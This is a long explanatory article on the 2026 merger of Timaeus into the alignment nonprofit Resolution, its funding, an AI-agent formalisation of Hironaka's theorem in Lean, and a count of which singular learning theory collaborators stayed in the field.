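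## The merger into Resolution in 2026

In June 2026, four months before the Dresden meeting, Timaeus stopped being a separate organisation. Its researchers joined members of the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, to found a nonprofit under the name Sequent. The AISI team had run the Alignment Project, a £30 million research funding programme.

The founders then learned that a friend and former colleague had launched another Sequent about a month before them. That company works on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software does what it should. Two weeks after their own launch, the founders changed their name to Resolution. Resolution gave two explanations for the new name. One is resolution in logic, a method of generating proofs that can, for example, derive "B or C" from "A or B" and "C or not A". The other is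 Hironaka's resolution of singularities, the theorem behind SLT.

Resolution listed seven founders. Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from AISI, where Irving had been chief scientist after working at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind. Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus. Murfet had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research there. The founders wanted 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, compared with the six people Timaeus had employed in early 2024. Most would work in Berkeley, and others would work remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

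### One theory among several

Timaeus had existed to apply SLT to alignment. At Resolution, SLT is part of one research area out of five that the founders said they were excited about:

| Area | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Debate and other ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors |
| Learning theory | SLT, computational mechanics and other theories of deep learning |
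| Heuristic arguments | Working out what a model knows from its mechanism, and estimating the chance of very rare behaviour |
| Game theory | Agent foundations, and the design of rules that give agents good incentives |
| Personas | Simple patterns that underlie a model's behaviour |

The founders did not expect to cover all five areas at once, and said the final list would depend on whom they could hire. Each research director would choose a direction, hire a team, and report to Irving.

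They combined these areas because they doubted that any one of them would succeed alone. Resolution said that SLT might show when and how to intervene in training, but not which behaviour to aim for. In the bracket experiment, for example, Wang and Murfet could push small transformers towards either rule, but they could not tell from the geometry which one to prefer. They knew because the task was simple enough for a person to define. When no person can check a system's work, someone also needs a method of deciding which behaviour is good, and scalable oversight is meant to provide one.

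Scalable oversight also has a gap that learning theory might fill. One can sometimes prove that honesty is the best strategy in a debate between two AI systems, but the proof is of little use if training settles on a cruder strategy that usually persuades the judge. SLT describes this competition between accurate and simple regions of parameter space, so researchers could use a theory of which solutions training reaches to tell when a debate protocol would work in practice.

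The founders hoped to prove guarantees of the form "with enough data and training time, this method has a tolerably low chance of producing unsafe behaviour". They would assume that training has certain properties, rather than prove the guarantees for neural networks, and then try to bring real training closer to those assumptions. The further real training is from the assumptions, the less confidence the guarantees provide. Applying Watanabe's theorems to SGD has the same weakness.

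Some people who share the founders' worry about superintelligence doubt that the plan can work. In a debate at ILIAD's third conference in August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on alignment, told Irving that current human institutions probably could not align superintelligence. Irving strongly disagreed. The LessWrong user gustaf (2026) published the text of the debate in *Transcript*.

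Inside Resolution, Gillen had doubts too. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, he announced that Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni would join him there. He thought their work was unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence came soon, and considered efforts to delay it generally more important than technical research. He had also worried that a focus on automating research might speed up AI. His best guess was that Resolution would avoid such work, but he asked readers not to take the team's arrival as endorsing everything else Resolution did.

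### Why they wanted a large organisation

The founders' plan relied on AI agents doing much of the research. Agents can produce experiments and arguments faster than anyone can check them, so it is hard to tell real progress from apparent progress. Resolution argued that theory helps by adding a second kind of test, since a claim has to survive an attempt at proof as well as an experiment.

Suppose that agents produce 1,000 claims, of which 10 are true, and that an experiment passes every true claim and a tenth of the false ones. Then 109 claims pass, and only about 9% of them are true. If an attempt at proof also passes every true claim and a tenth of the remaining false ones, about 20 claims are left and half of them are true. But this works only if the two filters make different mistakes. If an agent has defined "honest" badly, both the proof and the experiment may use the bad definition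 and pass the same false claim.

Irving thought theory might be unusually easy to automate. He told Reed (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, that models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples, run numerical tests and verify proofs. He also valued negative results, because if someone shows that an alignment method faces a fundamental obstacle, developers can drop it and governments have a stronger reason to slow AI development.

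Automation on this scale requires access to the best models and money for computing. The founders expected AI companies to share some of their strongest models only with organisations that could protect them. Good security is expensive, and one organisation with five research areas has to pay for it only once. The founders also thought one large organisation would raise money more easily than several small ones.

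They also gave a reason that depends on how soon superintelligence arrives. Irving expected it in roughly two to three years. In that time, separate groups that exchange results every six months would have four to six exchanges, whereas people in the same building can talk every day.

Joining an AI company would have given the founders models, security and money at once. They stayed outside partly because they thought safety research at the companies had narrowed to too few approaches, and partly because "we might need to yell" if they found only obstacles.

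### The Coefficient Giving grant

The founders had set out to raise $100–150 million. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave them $160 million. Resolution described this as a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and on its computing needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to other researchers. The founders planned to spend the computing money on AI agents and on small and medium-sized experiments, and ruled out large training runs.

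The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Kidd had thought in 2023 that larger funders were too slow, but Coefficient Giving already knew Timaeus, which was half of the new organisation. It had given Timaeus two grants in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million.

Resolution could also offer salaries well above what universities and nonprofits usually pay, though it couldn't match the shares that AI companies give their staff. Timaeus had paid less than usual even for AI safety. A professor with a family and a mortgage could now consider the move, but hardly could have in 2023, when the founders were inviting professors to Oxford.

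Coefficient Giving was Resolution's only funder at the start, a narrow funding base for an organisation that values its independence. The founders hoped to raise larger sums from several sources later. They expected much of the new money in AI safety to come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people made rich by Anthropic's stock market listing, but Resolution may need to criticise both OpenAI and Anthropic.

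### Manifund's claim of a 53-fold return

The grant made the regrants that started Timaeus look very good in hindsight. Manifund's *when you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats Timaeus as a startup and its early donors as investors. It credits Timaeus with 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million, and divides that by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023, which gives about 53. Manifund concludes that its regrantors' $143,000 "would have grown 53x", to $7.6 million, which is more than the $5.2 million it had spent on regranting in total.

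The answer depends heavily on the 20%, and on whether one counts the conditional part of the grant:

| Credit to Timaeus | Return on the full $160 million | Value of the $143,000 | Return on the $108 million base | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13x | $1.9 million | 9x | $1.3 million |
| 20% | 53x | $7.6 million | 36x | $5.15 million |
| 50% | 133x | $19.1 million | 90x | $12.9 million |

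With only the base counted, Manifund's own 20% leaves the stake just short of the whole regranting budget.

Manifund calls 20% conservative because about half of the founding team came from Timaeus. By headcount, the share would be four out of seven. But SLT is only part of one of the five research areas, which suggests a share below 20%, and Irving, the best-known founder, became chief scientist. A fairer measure would be the difference between this grant and what Coefficient Giving would have given Irving's group without Timaeus. Nobody has published an estimate of this.

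The comparison with a startup also leaves out dilution. Manifund assumes that Timaeus would have sold the same fraction of itself every year. If that fraction were 20%, the sales in 2024, 2025 and 2026 would each have cut the first investors' stake by a fifth, leaving them with 51% of their original stake. Their return would then be about 27-fold instead of 53-fold. Later funders paid for most of the research that Timaeus brought to the merger, and in a startup, dilution would account for their contribution.

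A deeper problem is that Manifund's calculation treats later grants as a return. Startup investors eventually want profits, and a high price in a later round suggests that other people expect them. A charity's later grants are money it has yet to spend, and the return would be whatever it does to make AI safer. The calculation would give a theory that attracted $160 million and then failed the same score as one that attracted that much and succeeded.

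The $143,000 in regrants seems to have been well spent because, as Hoogland said, it let the team start months earlier.

### A machine-checked proof of Hironaka's theorem

In October 2026 Resolution reported that AI agents had written a proof of resolution of singularities in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Clark (2026) quotes much of the report, *Formalizing Hironaka's Resolution of Singularities*, in issue 478 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*.

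One researcher first wrote two plans with the help of agents. The first was a high-level outline that a person could follow. The second ran to 112 pages and divided the proof into very small steps that stayed close to the published literature. The researcher then put one agent, the orchestrator, in charge of carrying out the detailed plan. It started other agents, which worked out the mathematics informally, wrote the Lean code, or checked that the project was on track.

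According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Expand Research Roles as Mirendil Says a Researcher Directed Training* (2026), the agents worked from 4 to 10 September, and a final audit followed on 11 September. The researcher intervened about 30 times in those seven days. The agents produced about 600,000 lines of Lean, and Resolution put the cost at $135,000. That amount is close to the total that Manifund's regrantors gave Timaeus in 2023.

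The cost comes from the tokens the agents processed. They read about 100 billion and wrote about 300 million. About 90% of what they read was text the system had recently processed and could reuse cheaply. The agents wrote about 500 tokens for every line of finished code, many times more than a line contains, so most of their output must have been reasoning, failed attempts and messages to one another.

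The week does not include all the work. The researcher had to write the plans first, the agents used instructions that Resolution had distilled from earlier formalisation projects, and the code needed substantial reorganisation afterwards. Still, this is very little human labour for a proof of this length.

The formalization lets agents build on a computer-checkable version of Hironaka's theorem, which mathematicians had accepted since 1964. The project covers the original theorem and later treatments, including one for analytic spaces. This matters for SLT because some loss functions, such as that of a tanh network, are analytic but not polynomial. If an agent proposes a new bound on λ for some kind of network, Lean can check the whole argument, including the part that relies on resolution of singularities. Resolution reported that it had already used the library to extend parts of SLT.

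Resolution also hoped that the library would lead to a better understanding of sampling, and so to better patterning. Hironaka's theorem guarantees that good coordinates exist, but it does not find them for a network with a billion weights or establish whether SGLD explores the region around those weights properly. In the billion-parameter model that Ji and colleagues studied, the sampler failed for practical reasons that a formal proof does not remove. As EconoTimes noted, Resolution did not report a test showing that any model had become safer. It expected to publish more on the connection with SLT within months.

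### Which mathematicians are still worth recruiting

The proof weakens one of the main arguments for bringing geometers into alignment. Timaeus had counted on established scientists being able to enter the field through problems such as finding λ for a new kind of model. An organisation that can formalise Hironaka's theorem in a week will probably give many of those problems to agents.

The agents had followed a detailed plan for a theorem whose proof was already in the literature, but AI was also proving new theorems by then, and it soon did so in geometry too. On 6 December 2026, Bhatt and Kollár (2026), in *Resolutions*, released 4.5 million lines of Lean that an anonymous person had sent them. The code proves resolution of singularities in positive and mixed characteristic. Hironaka's theorem covers number systems like the real numbers, which is all that SLT needs. Geometers had tried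 for sixty years to extend it fully to systems in which adding 1 to itself enough times gives zero. Bhatt and Kollár did not say how the sender had produced the code, but it is hard to imagine anyone writing that much by hand.

For Resolution's proof, people chose the theorem because SLT depends on it, judged whether a 112-page plan was faithful to the literature, and noticed when the agents needed help. Lean can't do this, because it checks that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. For example, a careless version of Hironaka's theorem might require only new coordinates in which the loss becomes a product of powers. Coordinates covering a small patch far from any singularity would meet that requirement, since the loss there is just a positive factor. Lean would accept the proof even though the result would be useless for the volume law,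 whereas a geometer would quickly spot the missing condition.

Specialists in formal proof were making a similar argument that autumn. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcomed AI's skill at proving theorems but were deeply concerned by calls to formalise everything as fast as possible. They thought this rush was more likely to do lasting damage than merely to waste resources. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry recommended in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) that subject experts guide the building and maintenance of formal libraries.

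Resolution had taken the same view of research in general at its launch. Its founders wrote that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models did not yet match the best researchers at deciding which theorems to prove. So they wanted to gather people with good judgement and give them many chances to use it. This favours mathematicians who can see what needs to be defined in an alignment problem, even if others could finish the proof faster. Such people are rarer than competent geometers and harder to identify from their publications. Their advantage may not last, because the founders also planned to record how experts make these decisions so that models could learn to make them.

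The founders acknowledged that people usually acquire this judgement over years of work with a mentor, but wrote that they did not currently plan to recruit or develop researchers who still need substantial mentorship. They admitted that Resolution might reduce the openings for such people, because it would compete for experienced researchers who might otherwise found organisations that train juniors. They called this effect unwelcome and asked for ideas on how to offset it.

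The policy makes sense if Irving is right about the timing, since a student who began a doctorate in 2026 would finish after superintelligence had arrived. Irving also said that superintelligence could take ten or twenty years, and hoped it would. In that case, the field will lack researchers it needs because nobody trained them in the 2020s. The mathematicians at the Harvard summit drew the opposite conclusion from the same advances in AI, and their main recommendations included training and funding students and early-career researchers.

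Resolution has left some room for exceptions. Gillen wrote that the agent foundations team planned to hire interns and junior researchers once it had recruited more experienced ones. On MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)*, a page for applicants to the mentoring programme, Holness-Tofts offers to supervise fellows and suggests that one might launch or revamp a fellowship at Resolution, or run a workshop with leading academics. But he is looking for people to recruit talent, run operations or found organisations, not young mathematicians who want to learn research. A graduate of Iliad's April course in London would still have had to find a mentor elsewhere.

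## How many mathematicians stayed involved

Nobody seems to have published a follow-up survey or a list of participants for the Berkeley summit or the three meetings that autumn, so it is impossible to calculate what share of the summit's roughly 180 participants stayed involved. Even the total is uncertain, because the organisers' figures for online and in-person attendance may overlap. A useful rate would cover only mathematicians who were new to the subject, and someone would need their names to find out what they did afterwards. Dividing the number of known SLT researchers by 180 would not help, since some of them may never have attended.

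A survey of the summit's participants was feasible. In a comment under *AI Safety Europe Retreat 2023 Retrospective* (2023), Magdalena Wache reported a survey from four months after a different meeting. It drew 36 replies, about 54% of the participants, so roughly 67 people had attended. If 80% of those who replied to such a survey had stayed in a field, the true rate could be anywhere from 43% to 89%, depending on what the others had done. No such range can be calculated for the summit. Lin's announcement mentions free registration, so the organisers may still have a list of addresses and could write to the participants.

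### A group with names

The best substitute is a list of thirteen active collaborators that Timaeus published at its launch in October 2023. Adding Murfet and Lin makes a group of fifteen. This group is not a sample of the summit's participants. Murfet, Wei, Lin and Carroll spoke there, but it is unclear how many of the other eleven attended.

The list also differs between versions. The version on the Effective Altruism Forum has thirteen names, and a dated copy of *Announcing Timaeus* gives the date as 22 October 2023. Another version has only nine names, leaving out five doctoral students at the University of Melbourne (Lau, Chen, Gerraty, Hitchcock and Troiani) and adding Rumi Salazar, an independent AI safety researcher. The shorter version is probably a later edit, because it places Jake Mendel at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, while the longer one lists him as independent.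 The longer list is the better starting point because a list fixed at the launch can't have been adjusted for what its members did next.

A person counts as having stayed in SLT if they have a paper, post or job in SLT dated 2025 or later, a cut-off eighteen months after the summit. The same rule applies to alignment, and the same item can count for both. Papers are dated by publication, even if most of the work was done earlier. People with no qualifying paper, post or job are unclassified rather than counted as departures, because a departure would need its own evidence, such as a job in another field.

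### The count

*You Are What You Eat*, a position paper on SLT and alignment posted as a preprint in February 2025, gives a quick first check. It lists four of the thirteen as authors: Pepin Lehalleur, Farrugia-Roberts, Wei and Carroll. *SLT for AI Safety*, a series of posts drawn from the paper, has a longer list of co-authors that adds Furman, for a total of five. Murfet is on both lists. The paper uses SLT to make an argument about alignment, so all six people count in both categories.

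Three more count as having stayed involved, but only in SLT. Chen wrote *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) with Murfet, and in the same month Murfet and Troiani published their paper on Turing machines. Lau was first author of the paper on the LLC. He and his colleagues posted it in August 2023, but Timaeus lists it as a 2025 paper at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics. These papers develop the theory or its tools and do not by themselves show work on alignment.

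| Person | Position in 2023 | Tie to SLT before the summit | Latest work found | Latest position found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murfet | Mathematician, Melbourne | Published on it from 2020 | *Patterning in Practice*, 2026 | Resolution, 2026 |
| Wei | Statistician, Melbourne | Published on it with Murfet from 2020 | Position paper, February 2025 | Monash University, February 2025 |
| Pepin Lehalleur | Mathematician, Amsterdam | None found | Position paper, February 2025 | University of Amsterdam, February 2025 |
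| Carroll | Independent AI safety researcher | Melbourne thesis | Position paper, February 2025 | Timaeus and Gradient Institute, February 2025 |
| Farrugia-Roberts | Research assistant in AI safety, Cambridge | Melbourne thesis | Position paper, February 2025 | University of Oxford, February 2025 |
| Furman | Independent AI safety researcher | None found | Talk on SLT, May 2025 | Melbourne and Timaeus, May 2025 |
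| Lau | Doctoral student, Melbourne | Commented on Hoogland's introduction to SLT | LLC paper, 2025 version | Not found |
| Chen | Doctoral student, Melbourne | At Murfet's university | Paper with Murfet, April 2025 | Not found |
| Troiani | Doctoral student, Melbourne and Paris | At Murfet's university | Paper with Murfet, April 2025 | Not found |
| Mendel | Independent AI safety researcher | None found | Toy-model paper, October 2023 | Apollo Research, February 2024 |
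| Gerraty | Doctoral student, Melbourne | At Murfet's university | Not checked | Not checked |
| Hitchcock | Doctoral student, Melbourne | At Murfet's university | Not checked | Not checked |
| Burns | Neuroscientist, Brown University | None found | Not checked | Not checked |
| Lazaroiu | Mathematical physicist, Madrid and Bucharest | None found | None found | Not found |
| Lin | Mathematician | Doctoral thesis and 2011 workshop | Summit announcement, June 2023 | Not checked |

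The totals depend on how strictly one applies the rule:

| Test | Of the 13 collaborators | Of all 15 |
|---|---|---|
| SLT, 2025 or later | 8 | 9 |
| SLT, ignoring papers first posted before 2025 | 7 | 8 |
| Alignment, 2025 or later | 5 | 6 |
| Work or position known from 2026 | 0 | 1 |

At least 60% of the fifteen were therefore still involved in SLT in 2025, and at least 40% in alignment. The true shares could be much higher. Two searches for later work by Lazaroiu found nothing relevant, and Burns, Gerraty, Hitchcock, Mendel and Lin were not searched for individually. There is no evidence that any of the six left. Mendel's job at Apollo Research, which Timaeus mentioned in February 2024, would have counted for alignment if the cut-off had been a year earlier.

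If the count started from the nine-name version, five of the nine would have stayed involved in SLT, and five in alignment. The SLT share would fall from 62% of the collaborators to 56%, but the alignment share would rise from 38% to 56%, because the students left out of that version had qualified only through papers on SLT.

The last row is the most important for determining who was still involved in 2026, but it is also the least satisfactory, because Murfet is the only one of the fifteen whose position that year is known. Nearly all the evidence about the others dates from January to May 2025. Some may have moved on since, and others may have produced new work that would strengthen the count.

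### Murfet's move out of academia

Murfet was persuaded about alignment before the summit, but he stayed at the University of Melbourne for at least another year and a half. On AXRP in May 2024, he still spoke as a university researcher whose group had been studying SLT for three or four years.

A comment under *Announcing Timaeus* suggests one reason for the delay. The commenter, almost certainly Murfet, had plenty of experience supervising students and running an academic group, but called building a scientific institution "a next-level problem". He asked to meet people who had run research groups spread over several places, or who had balanced fundamental research with developing products. He was also asking colleagues in Melbourne for advice, but Timaeus was not purely academic, and their experience did not cover all the hard parts.

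Daniel Murfet left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, according to MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*. By then Timaeus was a more realistic employer for a professor. In its review of 2024, it reported a staff of eight, plans for up to twelve, and about $2.5 million for 2025. It also reported that its methods now ran on models with billions of parameters, which it said had removed its main worry about whether they were practical. Ji and colleagues later found serious problems with the standard sampler at that scale, but in early 2025 the research looked much less speculative than it had at the summit. Murfet does not seem to have explained how much Timaeus's growth or its technical progress influenced his decision.

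The move also put him close to the people he would found Resolution with. Timaeus was working with the UK AI Security Institute on two applications of SLT. One was to tell whether a model passes a test by memorising or because it has learned something general. The other was to find how far anyone could compress a model's weights, which affects how easily someone could steal them from a company's computers. When the two teams merged in 2026, Resolution gave their experience of working together as one of the main reasons.

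Murfet's case supports the idea that an established mathematician will change careers for alignment. But reading and conversation had changed his mind, and he changed careers only once there was an organisation that could employ him. A workshop could have done little to provide that job, except by helping such an organisation to form.

### A geometer who stayed in a university

Pepin Lehalleur was a postdoctoral researcher in Amsterdam when he helped teach the September 2023 workshop, and he lectured on SLT again in April 2024. His slides, *Singular learning theory: from Bayesian statistics to Machine Learning* (2024), start with singularities and reach statistics only after about thirty pages. There he warns the audience that he is not a statistician and that they should treat what follows as a noisy sample of the mathematical facts.

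The lectures gave geometers a reason to be interested that was unrelated to AI. The complex counterpart of the learning coefficient has links to many parts of algebraic geometry. Pepin Lehalleur asked which of these links also exist for the real version, a question that could occupy a geometer for years, and which of them matter for statistics.

He then worked on a problem of this kind. In *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) studied the set of matrix sequences whose product is a given matrix, which are the parameters at which a deep linear network fits its target exactly. They found that reordering the layers' widths changes neither the difference in dimension between this set and the whole parameter space nor the number of largest pieces in the set.

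Suppose the correct output is always zero. A network with widths 1, 1 and 2 has one weight, a, in its first layer and two weights, b₁ and b₂, in its second. Its output is correct if a = 0 or if b₁ and b₂ are both zero. The first condition gives the only largest piece of the set of correct weights, a plane in the three-dimensional weight space. A network with widths 1, 2 and 1 is correct when a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 0, which gives a single three-dimensional piece in a four-dimensional space. Each set has one largest piece, with one dimension fewer than its weight space. The learning coefficient is half this difference, so it is 1/2 for both networks.

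Three months after that paper, and seventeen months after the Amsterdam workshop, Pepin Lehalleur was joint first author of the position paper on alignment. The workshop's invitation had not mentioned alignment. His case is the best evidence in the group that a geometer who starts with the mathematics can end up arguing about alignment, and he did so without leaving his university. It is unclear where he worked after February 2025.

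His case also shows how much the count depends on small accidents. His paper with Rimányi, a substantial piece of SLT research, came out in November 2024, a few weeks too early to count. If he had not also joined the position paper, he would be unclassified.

### Traffic in the other direction

Furman began in alignment, as an independent AI safety researcher, before he joined the staff of Timaeus. In May 2025, he explained Watanabe's theory to academics in an online seminar, *Introduction to singular learning theory* (Furman, 2025), for KTH, a technical university in Stockholm. KTH listed him under both the University of Melbourne and Timaeus.

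He counts as someone who stayed, but he was not a mathematician whom SLT had drawn into alignment. Three others on the list, Carroll, Farrugia-Roberts and Mendel, also worked in AI safety at the launch. Only Wei, Lazaroiu, Pepin Lehalleur, Murfet and Lin in the group were established in mathematics, mathematical physics or statistics. Three of these five have qualifying work, and two of the three, Murfet and Wei, had been publishing on SLT since 2020.

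### A participant who gave up on SLT

No one in the group of fifteen is known to have left. The clearest account of a departure comes from someone outside the group, who left only temporarily. *My hopes for alignment* describes how its writer lost faith in the theory after attending the Berkeley summit. The writer thought the ideas over, tried to put some of them into practice and got disappointing results. SLT then seemed to the writer to depend on too many layers of speculative argument, as did infra-Bayesianism, another mathematical theory of intelligence and alignment.

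The writer changed their mind and returned to SLT because of an experiment, not another meeting. Nina Rimsky and Dmitry Vaintrob had studied a small network trained on modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2). They showed that some of SLT's predictions held there with what the essay calls "spooky accuracy".

A survey taken after the failed attempts would have counted this person as a departure, though a later one would have counted them as a success. The writer already knew about SLT before going to Berkeley, so the summit didn't introduce them to the theory, and it wasn't enough to keep them interested. One essay can't show how common this was. Permanent departures are probably harder to find than temporary ones, because people who give up on a theory for good seldom publish an essay about it.

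### How far the list flatters the meetings

Timaeus drew up its list almost four months after the summit and included only active collaborators. Suppose twenty mathematicians new to SLT had come to Berkeley and two had kept working on it. The October list would have included only those two, and anyone who followed up the people on it would find that everyone had stayed, although only 10% of the newcomers had.

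The early Melbourne theses on SLT are a real example of this selection. Two of the four people who wrote them, Carroll and Farrugia-Roberts, are on the list, and both stayed. The other two, Tom Waring and Spencer Wong, may also have continued with the subject, but they are not on the list, so anyone who starts from it will not look for them.

The evidence about the people on the list has a second bias, because Murfet co-authored every paper used here to show that someone stayed. The count therefore partly measures who was still working with Murfet. A former student who took SLT to a different research group, or to an AI company that publishes little, would be harder to find.

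Official web pages are no more reliable. Murfet's profile at the University of Melbourne gives his interests as logic, algebraic geometry and topological field theories, and its list of recent publications stops at 2018. Someone relying on that page would conclude that he had never worked on SLT.

Tracking a fixed group also misses people who joined later. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) cites a 2026 paper on learning coefficients by Max Hennick and Matthias Dellago, neither of whom was on Timaeus's list. So the field could have grown even if several of the original collaborators had left.

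### Recruited by the meetings, or only retained

Of the nine people who stayed in SLT, five (Murfet, Wei, Carroll, Farrugia-Roberts and Lau) had a documented tie to it before the summit, so the meetings can't have recruited them. Chen and Troiani were doctoral students at Murfet's university and could have learned the theory there. The clearest candidates for recruitment through the meetings are therefore the other two, Furman and Pepin Lehalleur.

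The earliest evidence linking either man to SLT is the programme of the Amsterdam workshop in September 2023. Both spoke there, so that workshop cannot have introduced them to the subject. The summit could have, since it had ended eleven weeks earlier and most of its participants were online. But there is no record that either man attended, and Pepin Lehalleur could also have heard about SLT at the University of Amsterdam, where he worked, from Hoogland and van Wingerden, who had both studied there, or from their contacts.

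The number of people the meetings might have drawn into alignment is just as small. Of the six with recent alignment work, only Wei and Pepin Lehalleur could plausibly have come to the subject that way. Murfet, Carroll and Farrugia-Roberts were interested in it before the summit, and Furman was working on AI safety by the time of the launch. Wei spoke at the summit, but she had worked with Murfet for years, so his change of direction is more likely to have influenced her.

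So Pepin Lehalleur is the only established mathematician in the group who may have entered both fields through the meetings and is known to have stayed until 2025. Lazaroiu could be a second if later work turns up. The meetings could not have brought Lin into SLT, because he had written his doctoral thesis on integrals in Bayesian statistics long before alignment researchers took up the theory.

The meetings more plausibly helped keep people involved. The position paper's preprint has eight authors, with affiliations at seven institutions in Europe and Australia. Wei had moved from the University of Melbourne to Monash University, Farrugia-Roberts was in Oxford, and Carroll split his time between Timaeus and the Gradient Institute. People this scattered can easily move on to other projects, and a week together near Oxford or Berkeley gives them a reason to start a paper. But they also had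 online seminars and a Discord server, which cost much less and ran all year.

Employment is a simpler explanation for some of them. Three of the nine, Murfet, Carroll and Furman, had positions at Timaeus in 2025. The length of a doctorate may explain why the doctoral students stayed, since a student a year or two into a thesis on SLT in 2023 would probably still have been publishing on it in 2025, with or without any conference. The choices Lau, Chen and Troiani make after they graduate will be a better test of whether they stayed.

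Most of the nine would probably still have been working on SLT in 2025 even without the meetings. Murfet and Wei had already been publishing on it for three years when the summit opened. The meetings' effect on alignment is harder to judge. Without them, Pepin Lehalleur might have remained a geometer with an interest in statistics. Timaeus might have taken longer to raise money without the summit to show funders. In that case, Murfet would have had no research post to move to in early 2025 and might have kept his tenured one.
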